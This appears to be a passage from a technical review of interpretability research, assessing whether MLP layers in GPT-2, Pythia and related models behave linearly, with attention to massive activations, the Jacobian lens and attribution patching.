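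The correlations are also imprecise. With 149 tokens, the 95% interval around 0.041 runs from about −0.12 to 0.20. Balogh probably calculated this correlation only over the listed tokens, and leaving out the low-loss tokens would push it closer to zero. Comparing listed with unlisted tokens would help. If only 10% of unlisted tokens exceeded 0.05 in the second text, the listed tokens' 31.5% would be evidence of a real difference between tokens.

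### A low score can hide a good detector

The gates also rank single positions poorly, which suggests that exceptions are hard to predict. In GPT-2 Medium, their AUC, the probability of ranking a safe position above one that needs the layer, is at most 0.61.

Balogh's labels split the positions at the median replacement loss, which is almost zero, so the label is nearly random for many positions. Suppose 10% of positions really need the layer and the rest fall on either side of the median by chance. Then only one-fifth of the positions labelled as needing the layer really need it. A gate that ranked those above every position with the opposite label, but ranked the ordinary positions at random, would have an AUC of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

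The trained gates are worse than a perfect gate, which would barely raise perplexity. At layer 0 of other models, they raise it by up to half as much as random choice would. But an AUC of 0.6 could mean anything from a weak signal at every position to excellent detection of rare exceptions. Training and testing the gates on the highest 5% of losses would distinguish these possibilities.

### Separating the token from its context

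Balogh also tried to split the MLP layer's input into two parts. The token part is the embedding, the vector with which the token enters the network, including its position. The context part is what remains after subtracting the embedding. Separate gates predicted the same labels from each part.

| Layer of GPT-2 Medium | Whole input | Token part | Context part | "Token type" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
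| 1 | 0.536 | 0.533 | 0.538 | 0.545 |
| 12 | 0.579 | 0.568 | 0.575 | 0.579 |
| 23 | 0.609 | 0.567 | 0.605 | 0.607 |

Balogh concludes that context carries virtually all of the signal, but in layers 1 and 12 the token part does almost as well. The last column is a bigger problem for this conclusion, because if the fourth gate used the token's category, as its name suggests, then the category alone predicts the labels as well as the whole input does. The preprint describes only the other three gates. Such a result would fit badly with the finding that token features explain about 1% of the variance, though a predictor can rank positions slightly better than chance and still explain very little variance in a noisy loss.

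The context part also contains information about the token. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found many neurons that fire for one particular word or word fragment, mostly in the first two layers. Their output to the residual stream identifies the token, and it remains in the context part after the original embedding is subtracted.

Subtracting the embedding from the input may not remove it properly, because the input is normalised and the embedding is not. Balogh reports a cosine of about −0.35 between the embedding and the remainder, and suggests that context overwrites the token. The cosine is not evidence of overwriting, because subtracting a vector from an unrelated one also leaves a remainder that has a negative cosine with the subtracted vector. If the input were perpendicular to the embedding, Balogh's average lengths of 3.1 for the embedding and 6.3 to 9.7 for the remainder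 would give a cosine between −0.49 and −0.32.

Studies of single neurons suggest that the token matters more in early layers and the context more in later ones. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) describes neurons in the lower half of networks that detect particular tokens. In GPT-2 models, *Universal Neurons* found that neurons responding to the previous token are most common in layers 4 to 6. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) removed earlier tokens from the context step by step and found that neurons in later layers generally needed much more context to activate. The gap between Balogh's token and context gates follows the same pattern, growing from 0.005 in layer 1 to 0.038 in layer 23. Balogh's tests of GPT-2 Medium leave out layer 0, where the token should matter most.

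### Can both preprints be right?

In GPT-2 Small, Balogh used eight neurons in layer 11 to predict which tokens had fit residuals in the top quarter. The neurons' on/off states alone predicted this with 79.2% accuracy. Always guessing "no" would be right 75% of the time, so the neurons eliminate only about a sixth of the errors. A decision tree using up to three yes-or-no tests of neurons per token did a little better, with 80.7% accuracy against a baseline of 74.7%.

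Prediction accuracy is therefore modest in both models. The neurons also belong to the layer under study and compute their values from its whole input, which mixes the token with its context. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show how well the token alone would predict the regime.

The two preprints also predict different quantities. The fit residual depends only on the MLP layer's input, while the replacement loss also depends on the later layers and the next token. A function word could regularly produce a large residual that has little effect on the prediction, particularly in the last layer, where some neurons mainly write to directions that barely affect the scores. Finally, Balogh's low correlation for function words at layer 23 comes from a different model with twice as many layers.

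Measuring both quantities at the same tokens in both models could settle this. With hundreds of occurrences per token, one could average each quantity by token in one text and use those averages to predict it in another. The accuracy of the predictions would show how much of each quantity the token determines. The evidence so far rules out a simple list of tokens that always need the nonlinearity, but it doesn't show that the token is irrelevant.

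### On and off, or more and less?

Balogh argues that the selection of exceptional tokens is abrupt rather than gradual, because the eight neurons' on/off states were about as good at predicting high residuals (79.2%) as their exact activations (78.8%).

But a set of on/off states can represent a gradual quantity. If neurons switch on one after another as the input moves along one direction, the number of active neurons shows how far it has moved. Layer 11 behaves somewhat like this, in that the norm of its output increases gradually as fewer of the group of seven neurons fire.

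The layer's effect on predictions is gradual as well. In the April follow-up, Balogh reports that the layer raises the correct token's probability by 0.187 on average when none of the seven neurons fire and lowers it by 0.020 when all of them do. The effect changes sign between four and five active neurons, which Balogh calls a sharp crossover. The sign is statistically clear on both sides, but the effect falls by only 0.018 between those levels, close to the 0.016 drop between three and four.

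The exact activations provide a more direct check. The table shows how often the neurons exceed different thresholds in Balogh's March data:

| Output after GELU above | Average of the seven neurons | Neuron 2123 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 79.2% | 13.1% |
| 0.1 | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 50.9% | 7.9% |
| 1.0 | 23.4% | 6.2% |

The seven neurons are on the bend between GELU's flat ranges for about 51% of tokens, although Balogh suggests that trained neurons use the flat ranges and avoid the bend. On those tokens, their output lies between 0.1 and 1.0, where GELU's slope rises from 0.64 to 1.11. Neuron 2123, which fires mainly when the seven are off, is more like a switch. It is rarely just below the firing threshold, though almost half of its activations above 0.1 are below 1.0.

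Balogh claims stronger evidence in the April follow-up, which reports that neuron 2123's activations form two humps, a large one near 0.3 and a smaller one above 1.5. A switch would be expected to produce such a gap. But only 5.1% of activations in the March data lie between 0.1 and 1.0, too few for a large hump near 0.3. The neuron also exceeds 1.0 on 6.2% of tokens in the March preprint but 11.3% in the April one. Both preprints used GPT-2 Small and WikiText-103, so the humps are weak evidence until someone explains the discrepancy. They also concern only one neuron, whose removal hardly changes the model's predictions.

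Exact activations do matter for the size of the layer's output. Using the same eight neurons, Balogh could explain 36% of the variance in the output vector's length with exact activations and 22% with on/off states. This is unsurprising, because each neuron adds its output weights multiplied by its activation. Balogh accepts this and describes the layer as "binary routing of continuous signals". The claim that the routing is binary still needs better evidence.

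### What failed polynomials can show

Balogh's other argument for switching is that smooth functions fail to fit the residuals. Balogh took the 10% of 100,000 tokens with the largest residuals, reduced their inputs to 50 dimensions, and used 70% of these tokens to fit polynomials of degree 2 to 7. On the other 30%, the polynomials explained at most 6% of the variance in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11.

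A general cubic in 50 variables has 23,426 terms, and a polynomial of degree 7 has about 264 million. Balogh had about 7,000 tokens to fit them. The penalty on large weights helps, but such a fit probably wouldn't recover even a smooth function reliably. Balogh repeated the cubic fit for layer 9 with only 10 dimensions, which leaves 286 terms, and it still explained just 4%. Overfitting is a poor explanation for that result, but the fit may have lacked the necessary information, because 10 dimensions leave out most of the 768 that determine which neurons fire.

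A sharp switch is not especially hard for a polynomial to fit. Suppose a function is −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, with inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1. After subtracting the best straight line, a cubic explains 44% of the remaining variance and a polynomial of degree 7 explains 70%. Polynomials fit poorly when a function has many bends in different directions, even if the bends are all gentle, and each of the layer's 3,072 neurons can supply a bend.

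Clustering the tokens before fitting the polynomials did not help. For all five clustering methods, the average R² on held-out tokens was negative, meaning the polynomials predicted worse than a constant would. Dividing function words into 2 to 16 groups improved the fit on training tokens but not on new ones. This is typical of overfitting, since each additional group leaves fewer tokens per polynomial.

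Balogh found no clusters in GPT-2 Medium with consistently low or high replacement losses, but the clusters still carry a little information. A position's cluster alone gave an AUC of 0.519, 0.570 and 0.611 in layers 1, 12 and 23, close to what the gates achieved with the whole input. Before clustering, Balogh reduced the inputs to 50 dimensions, which kept only 37% of their variance in layer 12, so clean groups could exist in the discarded dimensions.

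Paragraph breaks are the only case where a polynomial worked. In layer 11 of GPT-2 Small, a cubic explained 45% of the variance in their residuals on held-out tokens. Balogh interprets this as a switch with a single outcome that happens to resemble a polynomial. But if polynomials failing elsewhere is also a sign of switching, the switching hypothesis fits either result. The cubic may instead fit because paragraph breaks have similar inputs, since any smooth function looks like a low-degree polynomial over a small enough range.

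In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg work around the shortage of data by deriving the best-fitting polynomial mathematically instead of estimating every term from a sample. This requires assuming how the inputs are distributed, and the choice of distribution can matter a great deal.

### A mixture of experts inside the layer?

Boix-Adsera (2025), in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, tested the hypothesis that ordinary MLP layers in trained transformers behave approximately like mixtures of experts. A mixture of experts is a layer made up of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each input. If this is right, only a small part of an ordinary MLP layer's computation matters for any one token.

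The hypothesis builds on the observation that a network's activations are often close to a combination of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Suppose each input is exactly one of d perpendicular vectors and the layer has to copy it. A mixture can give each vector its own single-neuron expert and activate only the one that matches the input, whereas an ordinary MLP needs at least d neurons, all active. Boix-Adsera proves a general version for linear functions, in which inputs combine k nearly perpendicular dictionary vectors and activating k single-neuron experts is enough. Another theorem covers some nonlinear functions.

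The argument fails for Gaussian inputs, which vary in every direction at once. A few active neurons respond to only a few directions of the input, so the information in the other directions is lost. Boix-Adsera proves that, on these inputs, a mixture with fewer active neurons than half the input's dimensions can't approximate even the copying function, unless it has exponentially many possible combinations of experts.

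To test the hypothesis, Boix-Adsera trained small networks to imitate the middle MLP layers of Pythia-70M, Pythia-410M and Gemma-3-270M on about 4 million tokens of WikiText-103. Some were ordinary MLPs, and others were mixtures of 10,000 or 100,000 single-neuron experts, combined with a small MLP that was always active. With the same number of active neurons, the mixtures imitated the layers better, and in some cases they matched an ordinary MLP with eight times as many. For Pythia-70M, a mixture with 256 active neurons left 2.3% of the variance unexplained.

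In the control experiment, the layers received Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, and the mixtures had almost no advantage. The weights were identical in both experiments, so the advantage must come from how real activations are distributed.

This makes the result less relevant to regimes than it sounds. The copying function is linear, so its Jacobian is the same everywhere, yet a mixture of experts can implement it efficiently on suitable inputs. A mixture can therefore select different experts for different tokens even when the layer it imitates is perfectly linear. To look for regimes, one could subtract the linear surrogate first and train the mixtures to imitate only the fit residual. One could also check whether a mixture selects the same experts for a token in every context, since with up to 100,000 experts, some might just store the layer's response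 to common words.

Gated layers may have a related structure. *ExpertWeaver* (2026) finds that some neurons are active across many tasks and others specialise in a few, and it uses these activation patterns to convert a model's MLP layers into mixtures of experts without training. The proportion of each kind varies by layer. As with Boix-Adsera's mixtures, a change in which neurons are active does not necessarily mean that the layer follows a different linear map.

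### Does sharp switching come from narrow layers?

If GPT-2 Small does contain sharp switches, its narrow layers may be the cause, as Balogh suggests. The failed replications in the wider GPT-2 Medium (4,096 neurons per layer) and GPT-2 Large (5,120) are not evidence for this, because they reused neuron indices from GPT-2 Small.

Comparing these models is a poor test because they also differ in depth and in the size of the residual stream. In addition, all three have exactly four MLP neurons per residual dimension, so GPT-2 Small's layers are not narrow relative to their input. Some evidence points the other way. *Neurons in Large Language Models* found that neurons in the lower half of larger models respond to fewer different tokens, which suggests that extra capacity goes partly into more specialised neurons, though such neurons need not switch sharply.

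Balogh proposes looking for stronger switching in narrower versions of GPT-2 and in larger models after pruning. The cleanest test would be to train several models with the same depth, residual stream and data but different numbers of MLP neurons, say from 1,536 to 6,144. Each width would need a few training runs with different random seeds and a fresh search for the relevant neurons. If the hypothesis is right, the narrower layers should have more neurons with two separate peaks in their activation distributions and fewer that operate mostly on GELU's bend. Pruning is a less certain test because it also removes whatever the pruned neurons contributed, and the model would need retraining to distinguish a new switch from damage caused by the pruning.

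A fresh search of the last layers of GPT-2 Medium and Large, where Balogh expects the same pattern, would take less compute and could still count against the hypothesis. If the switching there were equally sharp, a shortage of neurons would be an unlikely cause.

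## How do first tokens and delimiters distort linear fits and averaged Jacobians?

In many transformers, a few tokens have residual stream values thousands of times larger than usual. This is most common for the first token of the text, but in some models it also happens for punctuation marks and line breaks. Large values have more influence on least squares fits and averages, so a handful of tokens can largely determine a linear surrogate or a mean Jacobian, even if the MLP layer behaves quite differently on all other tokens.

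### Massive activations and attention sinks

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) called these values massive activations and roughly defined them as values above 100 that are also about 1,000 times the median at the same layer. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of the layer's 40,000 or so values were massive.

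Massive activations occur in a few fixed dimensions and work much like a constant term, since they hardly depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Setting the massive activations to zero destroyed the model's ability to predict text, but setting them to their average values left perplexity at 5.47.

The tokens with massive activations vary by model. In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, only the starting token has them. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or line break has them too. In Mistral-7B and Falcon-40B, they also occur at other delimiters and at words such as "and" and "of".

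The same tokens are often attention sinks. An attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the current and earlier positions, and many heads put much of it on one token, usually the first, regardless of what the token means. Massive activations help create sinks by making a token easy for heads to single out, but sinks can form without them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra normalisation after each layer. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, while their measure of attention sinks fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%.

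### How an MLP layer writes them

In Llama and Qwen models, one or two early MLP layers write the massive activations. The middle layers add far smaller values, so the massive activations persist until late layers cancel them by adding roughly opposite values.

In the gated MLP layer of Llama 2 7B that writes the massive activations, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the activation function is almost the identity at the affected tokens. The output there is nearly quadratic in x, and a single input direction s dominates it. In each affected dimension,

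output ≈ λ·(s·x)²,

where λ is unusually large. All the affected dimensions share nearly the same s, which is why their values rise together in fixed proportions.

The slope along s is 2λ(s·x). A token whose input points along s therefore has a huge output that is also sensitive to small input changes, while a token with s·x near zero has neither property. This is a clear case of an exceptional regime, although the layer enters it smoothly.

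The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text, and it reliably ends up pointing along s. In the seven models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Some delimiters are in nearly the same situation because they attend mostly to themselves in early attention heads.

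Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced the first token's large activations in Qwen3-4B to layer 7. There, the normalisation before the MLP layer gives the first token a much longer vector than other tokens, and the MLP layer then amplifies it. In a linear fit to this MLP layer, the first token would be an outlier in both input and output.

Massive activations can form without gating. The 7-billion-parameter model's largest activation was 3,369 with GELU layers and 688 with purely linear feed-forward layers, which built the value up over several layers. A massive activation alone therefore doesn't show that the layer writing it is nonlinear.

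### GPT-2 and Pythia

GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. According to Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small turns the vector for the first position into massive activations. They tested this on 300 inputs of 40 tokens by measuring how much attention the second half of each input paid to the first position, in all layers but the first three and the last:

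| Change to GPT-2 Small | Average attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| First token's embedding set to zero | 0.561 |
| First position's vector replaced with the second's | 0.017 |
| Positions 1 and 2 swapped, using the MLP layer's version of the position vectors | 0.035 |
| Positions 1 and 2 swapped, using the raw position vectors | 0.557 |
| Three key-matrix columns zeroed, at the massive activations | 0.367 |
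| Three random key-matrix columns zeroed | 0.563 |
| All MLP layers skipped | 0.283 |

The attention sink depends on the position, not the token, and later layers rely on the MLP layer's transformation of the position vector. Half of the attention to it remains without any MLP layers, so massive activations from these layers can't be the whole cause of the sink.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured how much of the residual stream's variance lies along its first principal component halfway through each model. They also identified the two earlier MLP layers that write most strongly along that direction.

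| Model | Share of variance, all tokens | Share without first positions | MLP layers writing most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 96.7% | 3.9% | 2 and 0 |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 3 and 0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 3 and 4 |

In GPT-2 Small, first positions made up at most 1.3% of the sample (128 of 9,811 tokens) but contributed about 97% of the variance. This implies that a first token lies nearly 50 times as far from the average vector as a typical token does.

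These shares depend on sequence length. Delisle and Tan's sequences averaged about 77 tokens. If GPT-2 Small received 1,024-token sequences instead, far fewer tokens would be in first position, and by the same arithmetic the dominant direction would hold about 68% of the variance. Two studies of the same layer could therefore report different fits only because they used different sequence lengths.

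In Pythia, leaving out the first position changes little, so other tokens must also have extreme values. With first positions excluded, Delisle and Tan found that the variance along Pythia-160M's dominant direction was 4.0 times all other variance in 128-token contexts and 1.2 times in 512-token contexts. If each context had a fixed number of extreme tokens, quadrupling its length would reduce the ratio about fourfold, which is close to the observed drop. These tokens could be the first full stop or line break in each context, as in LLaMA2-7B, but this is a guess.

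The dominant direction also affects predictions. When Delisle and Tan removed the variation along it from the middle of GPT-2 Small, the loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73. Replacing each token's value along this direction with the average for its position reversed almost all of the increase. In Pythia-160M the loss rose from 3.98 to 4.20, and the same replacement reversed only about two-thirds of the increase, so position alone does not determine the value there. When Fahradyan and colleagues zeroed the six largest activations in Pythia-160M, its accuracy fell from 41% to 21%. Zeroing six random activations left it at 40.6%.

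### How a few tokens can produce a high R²

Suppose 2% of tokens have an output of 100, and the outputs of the rest vary around zero with a variance of 1. A linear map that predicts the 2% exactly and gives zero for the rest has an R² of 0.995, although it explains none of the variance among the other 98% of tokens.

Something similar may have happened in Whipp's fits. Layer 2 of GPT-2 Small had a near-perfect overall R² but a poor fit on the median output dimension, and it is one of the two layers that write most strongly along the dominant direction. In Pythia-160M, R² was much higher at layer 3, also one of that model's two strongest-writing layers, than at layers 2 and 4. Late layers that cancel massive activations could have inflated scores for the same reason, which may be why the fit was so good at Pythia-160M's last layer. The match is imperfect, since layer 1 of GPT-2 Small also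 scored high but isn't one of the two strongest-writing layers, while layer 0, which is, scored lower. Refitting without the extreme tokens would show whether they inflated the scores.

Delisle and Tan give a formula for how misleading such a score can be. They derived it for sparse autoencoders, which approximate a vector as a sum of a few learned directions, but it applies to any fit that reproduces the dominant direction almost perfectly. If that direction holds a share w of the variance, then

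unexplained share elsewhere ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w).

Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction. If one direction held 99.5% of the output variance in layer 2 of GPT-2 Small, an overall R² of 0.996 would mean an R² of 0.2 on the remaining variance.

Extreme tokens can also make the surrogate itself worse. To produce a huge output for the first token, a linear map has to use an input direction that distinguishes this token from the others, but ordinary tokens also vary along that direction. If the map outputs 3,000 for the first token, and an ordinary token differs from the average by 1% as much along the direction, the map adds 30 to the ordinary token's output.

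Leaving these tokens out of the fit removes the distortion, but the resulting map may be useless at the excluded positions. When Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders for GPT-2 Small without the extreme vectors, the error on ordinary tokens fell only from 9.4% to 9.3% of the variance. On all tokens, the error was 3.5 times the variance, and inserting the autoencoder's output into the model raised the loss to 5.32, compared with 4.11 for an autoencoder trained on everything. A linear surrogate is less able to treat the extreme tokens separately, so excluding them might improve its fit to ordinary tokens more, but it would have the same problem at the excluded positions. A replacement test should therefore keep the original MLP layer at those positions.

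### Another possible reason why Pythia is harder to linearise

Massive activations might also help explain why linear surrogates do more harm in Pythia than in GPT-2. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the output of layer 3 in Pythia-160M, the loss rose by 0.77, which more than doubles perplexity. Doing the same to layer 2 or layer 0 of GPT-2 Small changed the loss by less than 0.02. So Pythia-160M depends much more on one early MLP layer writing its dominant direction correctly than GPT-2 Small does.

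Balogh tested layers 0, 2, 5, 8 and 11 of Pythia-160M, but not layer 3. Replacing layer 2 with its surrogate degraded the model by far the most. One possible reason is that errors from layer 2 change the inputs to layer 3, which then fails to produce the right massive activations. To check this, one could repeat that replacement and measure the dominant direction after layer 3.

First tokens may also account for some of the exceptional tokens in layer 11 of GPT-2 Small. In his April follow-up, Balogh found 206 tokens out of 204,800 on which none of the seven "consensus" neurons fired. 204,800 tokens would fill exactly 200 contexts of GPT-2's maximum length, 1,024 tokens. If Balogh divided the text this way, it had 200 first tokens, close to the number of exceptional ones. Contexts cut at arbitrary points would also sometimes begin with a word fragment or a line break, two of the types that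 Balogh found among the 206. The similar numbers could be a coincidence, but it would be easy to check whether the 206 tokens were in first position.

### Punctuation can also carry information

A full stop can matter for reasons other than the size of its activations, so leaving out all punctuation as well as first tokens may not be the safest choice. In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer true, false or unknown to short logic problems, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?"

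Chauhan and colleagues then set the residual-stream vectors of selected tokens to zero, one layer at a time. In five of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, accuracy stayed high when they zeroed every vector except those of full stops and question marks, and dropped sharply when they zeroed only those. The same was true of one of DeepSeek's 24 layers and none of Gemma's.

The result for question marks may have little to do with punctuation. The question mark ends the prompt, where a model would normally give its answer, so the necessary information should have reached that position by the later layers anyway. In GPT-2 Small, the question mark alone was enough in layers 7 to 11 and in layer 4. The full stops are more interesting, because zeroing them in any of layers 0 to 4 greatly reduced accuracy. They were not enough on their own in those layers, so other tokens also held necessary information.

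These results come from fine-tuned models, and the original GPT-2 may use full stops differently. Zeroing a whole vector is also a drastic change, and it doesn't test whether an MLP layer is linear at that token. Still, GPT-2 Small has massive activations only at the starting token, so the full stops must have mattered for some other reason. Separating tokens by the size of their vectors therefore makes more sense for a linear fit than discarding all punctuation.

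### What happens to an average Jacobian

In the toy layer, if 2% of inputs have slope 11 and the rest have slope 1, the mean slope is 1.2, which may be close enough for the ordinary inputs. If the exceptional slope were 1,001, the mean would be 21, which is wrong for every input. Measures based on squares are even more sensitive to the exceptional inputs. With slopes of 1 and 11, the exceptional 2% already contribute 71% of the mean squared slope.

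The effect of a massive activation on the averaged Jacobian depends on where one takes the Jacobian. In the MLP layer that writes the activation, the slope 2λ(s·x) can be very large, so the first token may dominate the average. In later layers, if the first token's residual vector is 50 times as long as a typical token's, normalisation shrinks the effect of a small change to it about fiftyfold, so the token contributes little to an average taken with respect to the residual stream.

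That shrinkage disappears if we instead take the Jacobian with respect to the normalised input x. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the normalised vectors of these tokens are almost identical in every text. Their Jacobians at a given MLP layer should therefore be almost identical too, so averaging over a thousand first tokens amounts to counting one unusual input a thousand times.

### The Jacobian lens

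The most prominent current method based on an averaged Jacobian is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It turns a residual-stream vector from the middle of a model into a ranked list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

For a layer ℓ, the method starts from the Jacobian of the final residual vector at position t′ with respect to the residual vector at layer ℓ and position t. The lens matrix is the average

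J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over source positions t, target positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. To read a vector h, one multiplies it by this matrix, applies the model's final normalisation, and uses the output matrix W_U to get a score for each token:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U·norm(J_ℓ·h)).

The averaging is meant to keep the effects a vector tends to have across many contexts and exclude those specific to one. The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so in its basic form it misses concepts that need several. It also has no constant term, so it omits anything the later layers would add regardless of h.

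Gurnee and colleagues describe the matrix as a first-order approximation and say the lens captures the underlying structure only approximately and incompletely. They found the lens's output noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. Their qualitative results held when they varied the number of prompts, considered only effects at the current position, or kept the attention patterns fixed while computing the Jacobians.

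They validated the lens mainly by intervening on the directions it finds. For example, suppressing these directions impaired a model's more complex internal reasoning but left it able to write fluently. This is evidence that the directions matter, but showing that the average Jacobian resembles the Jacobian in any one context would require a direct comparison, such as the consistency ratio that Ostrow and colleagues use.

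### Failed replications on GPT-2

A self-described beginner tested the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 Small and Medium and posted the results on an online forum. The study is small and has had no formal review, but it includes some useful checks. It compares the Jacobian lens with the logit lens, an older method that applies the final normalisation and output matrix directly to a middle layer's vector. The logit lens is the same as the Jacobian lens with J_ℓ set to the identity matrix.

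On 60 held-out prompts, the author recorded how highly each lens ranked the full model's top next-token prediction. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small. Its median rank was in the thousands in early layers, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting later tokens, where it should have an advantage. In GPT-2 Medium, it did worse at 22 of 23 layers. The supposed exception, with reported ranks of 221 and 220, was at best a tie.

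Refitting the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 Small without the first 16 positions improved the average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out the first 32 improved it to 408. The Jacobian lens still did worse than the logit lens at every layer.

Distortion from the starting token could explain the first improvement but not the second, because skipping 16 positions had already removed that token. The model has also seen little context at early positions, and these positions can have a large influence on the average because each can affect many later ones. In a 128-token sequence, the first 32 positions account for 44% of all pairs of source and target positions. If every pair counts equally, a lens fitted on the whole sequence relies heavily on tokens with little context.

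Another of the author's tests shows how a few dimensions can dominate the matrix. Keeping only the largest 1% of its entries made the Jacobian lens better than the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But the lens improved its score by ranking common tokens first. Across all 60 prompts, its top predictions included only nine different tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining matrix entries came mostly from two dimensions in which GPT-2 is known to have extreme values.

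A coding mistake seems unlikely to explain the overall failure. With the identity matrix, the author's code reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the computed derivatives matched the effects of small changes to the actual network. The original work fitted the lens on 1,000 prompts and the author first used only 30 sequences, but increasing this to 150 barely changed the result. The choice of model may matter more. GPT-2 is far smaller than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which provides many of the original examples, and the author notes that the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

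A second forum study, mainly about compute requirements, also found that the unmodified Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2 Medium. The study excluded the first 16 positions, so the starting token can't be the only problem. It also found that a few directions in the matrix had about ten times the gain of the residual connection and gave too much weight to grammar and punctuation.

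Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to the Jacobian, to give J_ℓ + λI, improved the results, unsurprisingly, since the sum approaches the logit lens as λ grows. At layer 12, however, the sum scored 0.294 and the logit lens 0.275, so the Jacobian may add something useful there. Some of the study's tests used only 32 samples, so the difference needs checking.

Neither study isolates the MLP layers. The lens matrix covers attention, normalisation and every later layer, so it could fail even if each MLP layer were linear. Measuring how much regimes contribute would require averaging the Jacobian of a single MLP layer with respect to its normalised input, once over all tokens and once without the extreme ones. In GPT-2 the extreme tokens are those in first position, but in Pythia other tokens also have massive activations and would have to be found first.

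## How accurate is a linearisation taken at one input?

A Jacobian computed at a single input is correct at that input, whereas an averaged Jacobian can be wrong for every input. How quickly the single-input Jacobian becomes inaccurate as the input changes matters because researchers often use gradients to predict the effect of a large change, such as swapping one name in a prompt for another.

### Attribution patching

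Activation patching is a common way to find which parts of a model cause a behaviour. Researchers run the model on two similar prompts, copy one activation from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. Copying activations between these runs shows which activations carry the information that separates the two answers.

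Every copied activation needs its own run, which quickly becomes expensive. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position. Nanda's shortcut, attribution patching, estimates each effect from a gradient:

estimated effect = (a′ − a)·∇L(a),

where a is the activation in the original run, a′ is its value in the other run, and L is the measure of the output, such as the difference between the scores of "Mary" and "John". Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all activations at once. For the attention heads of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt, Nanda puts the saving at about 30,000-fold.

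The formula is a local linearisation, so it fails when the change crosses a regime boundary. For the toy layer's step from 3 to 5, it again predicts a rise of 2 instead of 12. For the step from 5 to 3, it uses the slope at 5, which is 11, and predicts a fall of 22 instead of 12. The estimated effect is therefore either a sixth of the true size or almost twice it, depending on the starting input. Averaging the sizes of the two estimates gives exactly 12, but only because the boundary at 4 lies halfway between the inputs. Between 3.5 and 5, the average is 9 and the true change is 11.5.

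The result also depends on where in the layer one patches. When x goes from 3 to 5, the outputs of the toy layer's two neurons go from 5 to 7 and from 0 to 1. Multiplying these changes by the output weights, 1 and 10, gives 2 + 10 = 12, the right answer. These changes are measured after the activation function, so it doesn't need to be linearised. For this reason, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues patch neurons after the activation function in *AtP* (2024).

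### Measured accuracy on MLP layers

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (*RelP*, 2025) compared attribution patching with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts like Nanda's. They patched the output of each attention or MLP layer at each position and correlated the estimated effects with the true ones. The table also gives results for their own method, relevance patching (RelP).

| Model | MLP outputs: attribution patching | MLP outputs: RelP | Attention outputs: attribution patching | Attention outputs: RelP |
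|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 |

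Attribution patching was no better than guessing for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large. Patching a layer's output bypasses that layer's activation function, so the errors come from the later layers and the normalisation steps. The experiment therefore doesn't directly test whether GPT-2's MLP layers are too nonlinear for gradients to approximate well.

The accuracy of a linearisation probably depends more on the size of the change than on the layers the change passes through. Nanda found attribution patching, which uses this approximation, decent for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. The later layers can't fully explain the errors, because attribution patching estimates attention outputs well in GPT-2 Small and Medium, even though those outputs pass through the MLP layer of the same block and all the blocks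 above it.

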